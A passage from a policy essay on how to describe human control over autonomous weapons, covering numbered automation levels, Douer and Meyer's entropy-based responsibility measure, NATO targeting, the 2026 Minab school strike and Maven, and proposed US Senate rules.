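| Planners treat each level as a milestone | Misuse |

Levels of automation are still useful to designers. For a single function such as weapon release, the steps from advice to consent to a timed veto have a clear order, and everyone on a project needs to know which step they are building. Researchers also need distinct arrangements to compare. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), for example, compares manual control, full automation, and partial automation, in which the computer found and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Tracking errors were highest under manual control,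 and people responded faster to a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. Based on performance alone, the paper recommends that pilots keep the final decision to release a weapon.

Levels can also help people from different professions discuss a design. *Designing by Degree* describes how experts assessed three ways of dividing work between people and an uncrewed naval vessel. Two kept the same kind of delegation throughout, and the third used different levels at different stages of a decision. The experts thought the third best reflected operations, regulations and the available technology, and they could use levels to explain why a single level was not enough.

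Even the 2012 task force fell back on a single scale in its chapter on space systems, which sorts them by "degrees of autonomy", from limited to full. A few pages later, the task force states that no fully autonomous systems exist.

### Pentagon documents after 2012

The Board can only advise, so the Pentagon did not have to follow its recommendation. Directive 3000.09, issued four months after the report, has no numbered scale. The Board studied autonomy again four years later (Defense Science Board, 2016). In the summary of the new study, the Board concentrates on trust, testing and faster adoption, and wants people to be able to tell whether a system is working within its competence. The summary gives no numbered levels, but it describes a spectrum from expert advisory systems to autonomous vehicles, and the study includes an illustration of oversight "on the loop".

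Military researchers kept using levels, as Ruff and Calhoun did in their 2013 account of route planning. That use is easier to defend, because each level described one task and the experiment measured what people did with it. Many procurement specifications are not public, so it is hard to establish whether procurement offices also kept numbered levels in them.

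## Whether a weapon's level shows where human judgment lies

Governments often reassure the public by saying that a person approves every strike. This reassurance assumes that human judgment governs any engagement a person approves. If that were right, a weapon's level of automation would show where the judgment lies, because levels 1 to 5 on the ten-level scale require a person's approval or action and higher levels do not.

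Even the United States has rejected the simple inference that a weapon's level shows where human judgment lies. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American statement to the Geneva expert group that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgment, if any.

### Two officers who approve every strike

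Suppose the software proposes one target, a truck in the valley, to an officer who has ten minutes to decide. A second aircraft sends live video that the software has not filtered or labelled. The officer can look for launch rails, watch who gets out of the cab and check whether a bus is coming up the road.

A second officer, in a command post, receives 40 nominations an hour. Each consists of a map position and a short summary, such as "launcher, 94% confidence". At 90 seconds each, they fill the hour, so a three-minute phone call uses up the time for two.

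Both systems are at level 5, both officers are "in the loop", and both weapons are semi-autonomous under American policy. But if 5% of the labels are wrong, the second officer receives two mistaken nominations an hour and has almost no way to spot them. Even ten minutes with the same summary would help little, because the officer would still know only what the software had supplied about the truck.

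The second officer can still refuse a target that is too close to a hospital on the map, or one that the commander no longer wants to attack. That takes judgment about whether to strike a launcher at that spot, but the officer has to trust that a launcher is there.

### How much of the outcome the person settles

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, of Tel Aviv University, have tried to put a number on this difference. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once the machine's information is known. Whatever remains is the person's contribution. In the simple case of software that classifies objects and a person who decides whether to attack them, the formula is

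responsibility = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

*Z* is the outcome, attack or no attack, and *Y* is the software's label. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when two outcomes are equally likely. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the label is known. It is 0 if the label determines the outcome and 1 if the label has no bearing on it.

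Suppose the software examines 100 vehicles and nominates 50 of them. The officer with independent video approves 30 of the 50, while the officer with only the summary approves 49. Neither attacks a vehicle that the software did not nominate.

| | Independent video | Summary only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all vehicles attacked | 30% | 49% |
| Uncertainty about an attack, *H*(*Z*) | 0.881 | 1.000 |
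| Uncertainty left once the label is known, *H*(*Z* given *Y*) | 0.485 | 0.071 |
| Responsibility | 55% | 7% |

In the first column, a vehicle that is not nominated is certain to escape, which leaves no uncertainty. A nominated vehicle has a 60% chance of attack, which leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty. Half the vehicles are in each group, so the average is 0.485 bits, which is 55% of 0.881 bits.

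The measure improves on the ten-level scale by separating two officers whom the scale treats as identical. But it measures influence, and an officer can influence decisions without thinking about them. An officer who tossed a coin over each nomination would score about 62%, more than the one who studied the video, while an officer who carefully examined all 50 nominated vehicles and agreed with the software every time would score zero.

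The score also depends on which vehicles the analyst counts. If the records cover only the 50 nominations, the label is the same for every vehicle and provides no information, so the second officer's score jumps from 7% to 100%. An investigator working from a log of approvals could easily make this mistake, because the log would omit the vehicles the software discarded.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of an autonomous weapon in which the person always makes the final decision, but the person's responsibility still fell below 20% when the software was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects. It rose again if the person and the software's designers disagreed strongly about how serious mistakes are, since a sensible person then relies less on the software. They conclude that policies of keeping people in the loop are misleading and may leave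 operators blamed for outcomes they barely influenced.

In their model, a person in the loop and a person on the loop can have exactly the same responsibility. This result deserves more caution because it assumes that the person considers every target and acts in time. If the operator is distracted, responsibility differs between the two arrangements.

### Whether people know how little they contribute

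Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure on 60 students. The students played factory inspectors who judged from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective, while software showed a red or green light. The task was harder for half the students, and every student used both a weak and a strong version of the software.

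| Student's ability | Software's ability | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The predictions assume that people use the software as well as possible. They were fairly accurate except for weak students with strong software, who relied on their own judgment far more than they should have. A second experiment with 30 students gave almost the same figure, 43%. These students would have done better if they had copied the light. A designer who tried only to raise the operator's responsibility score could therefore cause more mistaken strikes.

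After working with each version of the software, the students rated how much they had contributed. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, their average ratings closely followed their measured responsibility (a correlation of 0.94). But six averages are little evidence of how well any one person judged their contribution, and we can't tell from a seven-point rating whether somebody who contributed 10% believed it was 10% or 40%. The ratings also depended more on how good the students thought the software was than on how much they had contributed.

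An officer at a targeting desk would probably judge their own contribution less accurately than the students did, who learned after every rectangle whether they had been right. The officer may never find out what was in the truck, and may have heard only that the software passed its trials.

### Judgment exercised before launch

The reverse inference is that a weapon that selects its own target carries no human judgment. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, attended courses and exercises and talked to more than fifty practitioners to study how Western armed forces choose targets. Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) describes targeting in NATO's doctrine as a six-phase cycle in which much of the selection happens long before anyone launches a weapon.

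Governments approve broad sets of targets before the targeting cycle begins. In the first phase, the commander turns political aims into military tasks and sets limits, including limits on harm to civilians. In the second, staff analyse, check and nominate possible targets and rank them on a list. In the third, they match each target with a suitable weapon or a non-lethal measure. Ekelhof suggests that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90% of targeting work, though debates about autonomous weapons usually focus on the weapon.

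A Harpy attack could involve much of this earlier judgment. Officers might spend two days establishing that one type of radar is a lawful target, that the coast where it operates is empty, and that the weapon will run out of fuel before it reaches a town. Nobody would approve the dive on a particular radar, but people would have thought much harder about that attack than the second officer can about any of 40 nominations. The Harpy's higher level of automation would wrongly suggest that its attack involved less human judgment.

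Some lawyers draw a similar conclusion. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that armed forces may lawfully use such weapons in many situations if they follow targeting steps like NATO's and people still decide when and how to use the weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that the law mostly regulates how weapons are used. An anti-tank weapon that might mistake construction vehicles for tanks is not unlawful in itself, but a commander has to consider whether any are likely to be in the area.

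Early human judgment goes out of date, as does any permission written before takeoff. Two days of planning help little if a fishing fleet with a radar similar to the target's arrives on the third day.

Responsibility can also be spread across so many people that nobody exercises it. The analyst may assume that the lawyer will check, while the lawyer assumes that the analyst has current pictures. Ekelhof quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff caught up in the daily routine can lapse into "blind target servicing", working through a list without thinking about its purpose.

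The early phases of targeting are no longer purely human, so human judgment may not lie there either. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) reports that Israel "banks" targets before a conflict in AI-enabled databases that track and update thousands of them, and that Maven partly automates American targeting work. Software could increase staff's control by giving them a better picture, or it could make the target list and leave them only to maintain it. Ekelhof recognised this danger and argued for studying autonomous targeting instead of autonomous weapons.

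### Certification as a substitute for approval

Cummings, whose strike simulator tested the 30-second veto, has proposed meaningful human certification as an alternative to meaningful human control. Before a weapon enters service, people would have to establish that it can recognise and hit its targets reliably enough. The proposal fits the experiments, because if a hurried operator adds little to a decision, careful engineers with months to test the software may protect civilians better than a veto does.

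Firlej and Taeihagh similarly distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. They find both kinds in the Pentagon directive's testing requirements and its rule that a weapon outside its limits must stop or request human input.

Certification has three serious weaknesses. First, trials cover only the conditions testers thought of, and an enemy will look for others. Second, ruling out rare mistakes takes thousands of trials, and a change of terrain or software may require repeating them. Third, a test can show that a weapon recognises launchers, but not that destroying a particular launcher is worth the danger to the farm beside it. The target's value depends on the battle, so someone has to weigh it much closer to the attack.

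CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studied recent military operations, recommends combining these safeguards. It found that focusing on the final "trigger-pull" would not adequately protect civilians, and called for a safety net of good practice in targeting, policy and testing. That seems right, provided that each part catches different mistakes, since three checks that all use the same old photograph can miss the same error.

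### Patriot crews and the school in Minab

In one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the system misidentified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British military inquiry listed Patriot's overly broad criteria for recognising such missiles among the causes. People had chosen those criteria before the battle, without the crew's 15-second deadline. Human judgment did shape the engagement, but the decisive judgment was poor and was made too early for the crew to correct it easily.

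The American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, raises the same problem on a larger scale, though important facts are still uncertain. It took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026); other counts differ. The school shared a block with buildings used by the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which were a lawful target, as Just Security explains. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

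*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to American officials, Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons during the campaign. That account covers the campaign as a whole and doesn't establish what Maven did in this strike. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and that human error was more likely.

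The Pentagon has investigated the Iran school strike but not published its findings. They reached US Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official blamed the delay on failures that went back years and involved several layers. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that they were still unreleased on 26 November.

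The public knows their contents only through press reports. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says investigators concluded that faulty intelligence, old images and excessive use of Maven had all contributed. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes failures in the target databases and a missed note that the site was a school.

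Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that the evidence shows its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his informed opinion rather than a finding of the inquiry.

If Petraeus is right, a human approved the strike, and that approval is supposed to ensure judgment. Semafor explains that approval might have made no difference because the reviewers had outdated information and, without comparing old and new satellite images, little reason to doubt the target. They would have been in the same position as the officer who had only a summary, whether an algorithm or a clerk had written it.

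The case is just as much a problem for people who trust earlier human judgment. If the reports are right, the mistake was in a database before the war began, and neither the staff who maintained it nor those who used it caught the mistake in time. Automation might have helped. The Decoder mentions experts who want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. Such a check would increase the machine's share of the work and could still have given someone a reason to recheck the target.

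### Counting targeting software as a weapon

CSIS wants the Pentagon to change its definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software that commands one. CSIS argues that the existing definition already depends on what a system does, so it makes little sense to apply it only to the drone or missile itself.

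Assessing a missile separately from the software that directs it can leave a gap. Suppose software picks a truck, chooses a missile and sends it the coordinates, with no person involved. An official who looks only at the missile finds nothing autonomous, because it just flies to a point on the map. An official who looks at the software may not regard it as a weapon. The Geneva text avoids some of this difficulty by describing a combination of weapons and technology, and American policy would benefit from being equally clear.

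The proposal would help less with the 40-nominations problem. Software that recommends targets and waits for approval doesn't engage them without further intervention, so it falls outside the proposed definition unless it also has an automatic mode. If a person approved the Minab strike, the definition might not have covered Maven's part in it. CSIS also says, more loosely, that the directive should cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would cover Maven, but it could also cover software that assigns fuel to bombers. Senior officials could not review that much software, especially if it changes every few weeks.

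CSIS also wants the United States to build and field this software faster, to keep up with Russia and Ukraine, and it treats the new definition as part of that effort. The two aims are compatible, but a review designed mainly to speed up adoption may not cover how long an officer has to examine each nomination.

The Pentagon should adopt the narrower wording for software that can order attacks itself. A separate, lighter rule would work better for software that only recommends targets. That rule could require developers to show what evidence the approving officer sees, how old it is and how many target nominations arrive in an hour. Calling the software a weapon would not by itself provide this information.

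### What a simple threshold can do

Defenders of simple thresholds have a good reply to most of this. An inspector can test whether a weapon fires without approval, but not whether the officer who approved an attack thought about the decision. Douer and Meyer's entropy-based measure needs good data on how often the software and the officer are right and how they influence each other. Armed forces would keep such data secret, and a new enemy deception could make it obsolete. Governments took years to agree on "identify, select, and engage", so they would be unlikely to agree on a minimum entropy score.

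A threshold that requires an officer to approve strikes provides some protection even when the officer is inattentive or poorly informed. The strikes stop if the officer faints, and attacks can't proceed faster than people can approve them. The rule also creates a record of who gave approval.

Thresholds can be hard to check because the approval requirement may be a setting that a crew can change in a menu. Inspectors would need access to the software and its logs, which few armed forces will give to foreigners. With that access, they could use the logs to show that an approval was missing, but nobody has a comparable way to show that human judgment was missing.

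A rule that requires human approval is worth having, as long as officials don't offer the approval as proof that someone judged the target. To show that someone did, they would need to know what the approver could see besides the machine's conclusion, how much time there was to look, and how often approvers had refused. A refusal rate near zero would be a good reason to insert known mistakes into the target nominations and count how many the approvers catch, because the rate could reflect either negligence or excellent software.

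## Describing human control along several dimensions

A level number does not record what an approving officer could see or how long they had to look. The four-stage profile records more, but it still describes one decision divided between one operator and one machine. Other researchers have proposed replacing the level number with separate entries that a designer or reviewer fills in.

### The Defense Science Board's three views

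In 2012, the Defense Science Board task force advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy and proposed a replacement framework in which designers examine a system from three views.

The *echelon view* covers who in the command structure does what. An operator controls the vehicle and its sensors, a team leader plans missions for several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the whole situation. For each of their functions, the designers record whether a person, a computer or both will perform it. The task force found that most automation was at the operator's level. Software flew drones along set routes, while staff often assigned dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand. Today, software can instead draw up the target list for a drone that a pilot steers, and an automation level assigned to the drone would not show this division of work.

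The *timeline view* covers the start, middle and end of a mission. For the drone in the valley, designers might write that the commander sets limits on its actions before takeoff, that software replans its route during the search while the operator approves strikes, and that software lands it.

The *trade space view* covers what the whole system gives up in exchange for more automation. The task force named five trade-offs. The examples in the last column are invented.

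| Trade-off | What designers balance | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Best results in expected conditions against coping with surprises | Software tuned on desert roads fails under trees |
| Plans | Following a plan efficiently against checking that it still fits | The drone keeps searching a valley the launcher has left |
| Impact | Concentrating decisions in one unit against spreading them | Two crews attack the same truck |
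| Perspectives | Close detail against the wider scene | The operator studies the truck and misses the bus behind it |
| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | A crew under pressure to hit today's target neglects civilian harm |

The task force wanted programmes to record these trade-offs in their requirements, designs and reviews, because designers otherwise make them without noticing. This is good advice, but the framework gives no way to measure the trade-offs. The task force said that balancing the first one would require a formal measure of brittleness, which it did not provide. It also recommended the echelon view partly to find places for more automation, so a completed record would not show that anyone had asked whether there was already too much.

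### Three dimensions and two axes

Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who have both worked on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, proposed a shorter description in 2015. A reviewer fills in three entries:

- the relationship between person and machine (in, on or out of the loop)
- the complexity of the machine, from a simple mechanical response to software that weighs many inputs
- the function that the machine performs

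These entries can vary independently. Scharre and Horowitz compare a toaster with a mine. Both are simple devices that work without a person once set, so only the third entry explains why the mine is so much more dangerous.

Firlej and Taeihagh give an example of why the third entry matters. They divide a weapon into four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers itself, and sometimes navigates, but a person chooses its target. The Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun, detects targets with motion sensors but does not move, navigate or fire by itself. The two weapons automate almost opposite functions, a difference that would be lost if each were given only an overall level.

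The complexity entry is the least useful to a regulator, since even a simple device like the CAPTOR mine can choose its own targets. It matters more to testers, because complicated software can fail in more ways.

In 2020, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected to the assumption that more automation means less human control, and put the two on separate axes. A digital camera can be high on both, because it sets the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses what to photograph and when. An airbag is high on automation and low on control, because nobody could deploy it by hand in time.

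A reviewer using this scheme rates a design from low to high on both automation and human control. A targeting aid that labels vehicles and also gives the officer the original video and ten minutes to study it could be high on both. If the same software showed only a map symbol and nominated 40 targets an hour, it would be high only on automation. Shneiderman's axes encourage designers to look for ways to achieve both instead of assuming that they must give up human control to get automation. The axes are less helpful when an incoming missile leaves only 15 seconds to respond, because a better display can't provide more time. They also don't specify how to measure control, so a manufacturer could rate a veto button as high control while a critic could rate it as low.

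### One drone described in two ways

Suppose the drone in the valley is at level 6, with a 20-second veto.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed a method called interdependence analysis, which they set out in 2014 as part of an approach called coactive design. Designers break a job into the abilities it requires. For each one, they rate whether the performer can do it alone, can do it alone but not always reliably, needs help, or cannot do it. They then rate whether a partner could make the work faster, could make it more reliable, must help, or cannot help. Finally they work out what each party has to be able to see, predict and direct in the other's work. A partial table for the drone might look like this:

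| Ability | Drone | Operator as partner | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find trucks | Alone, but misses some under trees | Can make it more reliable | A map of areas the drone has not seen clearly |
| Tell a launcher from a tanker | Alone, but makes mistakes | Can make it more reliable | The image, early enough to examine |
| Know that friendly troops have captured the launcher | Cannot | Must help | A quick way to mark a vehicle or area as off limits |
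| Steer the missile | Alone | Can only call it off | An abort command and a working link |

The third row shows a design fault. The drone cannot identify who holds the launcher, so it needs the operator's help, but at level 6 it attacks even if the operator does nothing. The designers could require the operator's consent before an attack, or they could make the drone hold fire until it has received a recent update on friendly positions. The label "level 6" correctly describes the 20-second veto but does not show this problem.

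The second description comes from *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross. It groups the practical means of control into limits on the weapon, controls on the environment, and ways for people to supervise the weapon and step in. A reviewer would record the types of target, the area, the duration, how the weapon fails safely, whether civilians are present, and who can stop it. Many of the measures in the later Geneva drafts are similar.

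Suppose the drone's software mislabels 1% of ordinary trucks as launchers. In one mission, the drone searches a remote valley for an hour and sees two ordinary trucks. In another, it searches the roads around a town for six hours and sees 60 ordinary trucks an hour.

| | Remote valley | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | 6 | 6 |
| Ordinary trucks seen | 2 | 360 |
| Expected false labels | 0.02 | 3.6 |

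The expected number of false labels is 180 times higher near the town, with the same drone at the same level of automation. If the commander cuts the second mission to ten minutes, the expected number falls to 0.1. A limit of one attack per mission would cap the damage, but it would not make the labels more accurate.

Each description leaves out information that the other includes. The limits would not show that the drone must be told about captured launchers, and the interdependence table could be the same for both missions. The SIPRI and Red Cross report doesn't set numerical limits, so someone still has to decide whether ten minutes near a town is acceptable.

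### Sharkey's scale of deliberation

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, kept a scale but based it on human deliberation. It has five steps:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software suggests several targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
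4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without a person.

Sharkey would rule out the last two steps and distrusts the third because of automation bias. His scale gives regulators a clearer moral ranking than the older ten-level scale, in which half the levels concern the options the computer offers or what it reports afterwards.

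The scale still has only one dimension, because it gives each weapon a single position based on who selects the target and who must act. The order of the steps is only a rough guide to how well a person can deliberate. An officer who has five seconds to choose a target from a blurred image is close to step 1 but can hardly deliberate, while an officer at step 3 who has ten minutes and live video to check one recommendation can deliberate quite well.

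Sharkey partly deals with this by requiring that the person understand the situation, have enough time to consider the target and the likely harm, and be able to call off the attack quickly. A reviewer would learn more from recording these conditions separately than from the step number.

### The Senate committee's requirements

American legislators have drafted their own list of separate requirements. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its annual defence bill on 10 June 2026 by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense (2026). *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026) has one section on policy for autonomous weapons and another on human oversight of the use of force.

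According to the Arms Control Association, the bill's provisions would require operator supervision, a way to intervene and fail-safes for manual control. Systems would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

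The committee took large parts of its text from Senator Mark Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. In Kelly's bill, every design requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable". Supervision, intervention and fail-safes are required only "when appropriate given system design", so a manufacturer could argue that a drone built to work beyond radio range does not need a way for a human to intervene. The requirements for information and records do not have this second qualification.

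Kelly's fail-safe clause also covers jamming, but its remedy, manual control, won't work if an enemy has jammed the drone's only link. The drone would need a second link, such as a fibre-optic cable, or an instruction to break off the attack. The clause on records is stronger. It covers target selection data, decision logic and the operator's actions in enough detail for a review after the attack. Investigators could see, for example, that an officer approved a strike after four seconds, but to judge that approval they would also need a record of what was on the officer's screen, which the clause does not mention.

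The committee's text largely follows another bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). That bill returns to using levels and sorts autonomous weapons into two "levels of human judgment". It defines them by the risk to life if a weapon fails, which is little or none at level 1 and moderate to high at level 2, and not by what judgment anyone must exercise. A Harpy that nobody supervises and a drone with a 20-second veto would probably both be at level 2.

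Under the Coons-Reed bill, reviewers would verify that a weapon follows the Pentagon directive's existing rule on time and area limits. Their approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". This is risky because a small software change can let a drone choose a new target, though the bill would also require testers to look for new operating states.

NOTUS points out that the Senate's defence bill does not specify what counts as appropriate human judgment. The separate requirements partly fill that gap, but they set no minimum time or amount of evidence, and no limit on the number of nominations.

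The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked a motion to take it up, in protest at the war with Iran. The vote was 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed, according to Legis1. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 to 212. As approved in committee in June, that version required the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating its directive, but left more to the department's discretion. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's text with the Senate committee's. If Congress does not finish before its term ends in early January, the bill lapses and the next Congress will have to start again.

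### Whether the schemes have passed any tests

A scheme is reliable if different reviewers describe the same weapon in the same way. No published test of this seems to exist for any of the schemes applied to weapons. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, since researchers could give 20 reviewers the same 30 weapon files and compare their descriptions.

The comparison would have to allow for chance agreement. Suppose two reviewers record whether a person or the weapon selects the target, and each writes "person" for 80% of the files. They would agree on 68% of the files by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 90%, that is 69% of the possible improvement over chance, or (90 − 68) / (100 − 68). Reviewers also have more to disagree about when descriptions are longer. With five independent entries and 90% agreement on each, two reviewers would write identical descriptions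 only 59% of the time.

Reviewers would probably agree on area and duration, which have units, but less on the complexity of a machine or the amount of control on Shneiderman's axis. They may agree least on the Board's five trade-offs. The list in the task force's report swaps the descriptions of "impact" and "perspectives" relative to the report's table and later discussion, so reviewers who relied on different pages would fill in those entries differently.

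Interdependence analysis has had some practical use that is relevant to procurement. Johnson's team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used coactive design in DARPA's 2013 virtual robotics contest and came first. Operators in the contest guided a simulated humanoid robot through tasks such as driving a vehicle and connecting a hose. This shows that engineers can use the method under a deadline, but not that the method caused the win, and the robot was unarmed. The analysis also takes work. A weapon with 40 required abilities and three possible divisions of labour needs 120 assessments, and engineers have to revisit some of them after each software change.

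The Board designed its framework for procurement, but no published comparison of weapon programmes with and without it seems to exist. The SIPRI and Red Cross limits would be the easiest to put in a contract. A tester can fail a drone that searches for 31 minutes when the contract allows 30, but would find it much harder to fail one for balancing its short-term and long-term goals badly.

Verification by another state is the hardest test for these schemes, and there seems to have been no public trial of it for any of them. Foreign inspectors could check some physical limits. For example, a drone that flies at 100 km/h on a battery that lasts 30 minutes cannot travel more than 50 km, whatever its software allows. A ten-minute limit in the drone's software would be as hard to confirm as an approval setting in a menu. Displays, training and the time officers take to decide would be even harder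 to check, because they can differ between command posts.

Governments could start with a joint exercise using a drone with no secret parts. One side would declare the drone's targets, area, duration and abort procedure, and the other would try to detect a violation by checking the logs and observing the flight. The exercise would show which parts of the declaration an inspector can check and how much access that takes.
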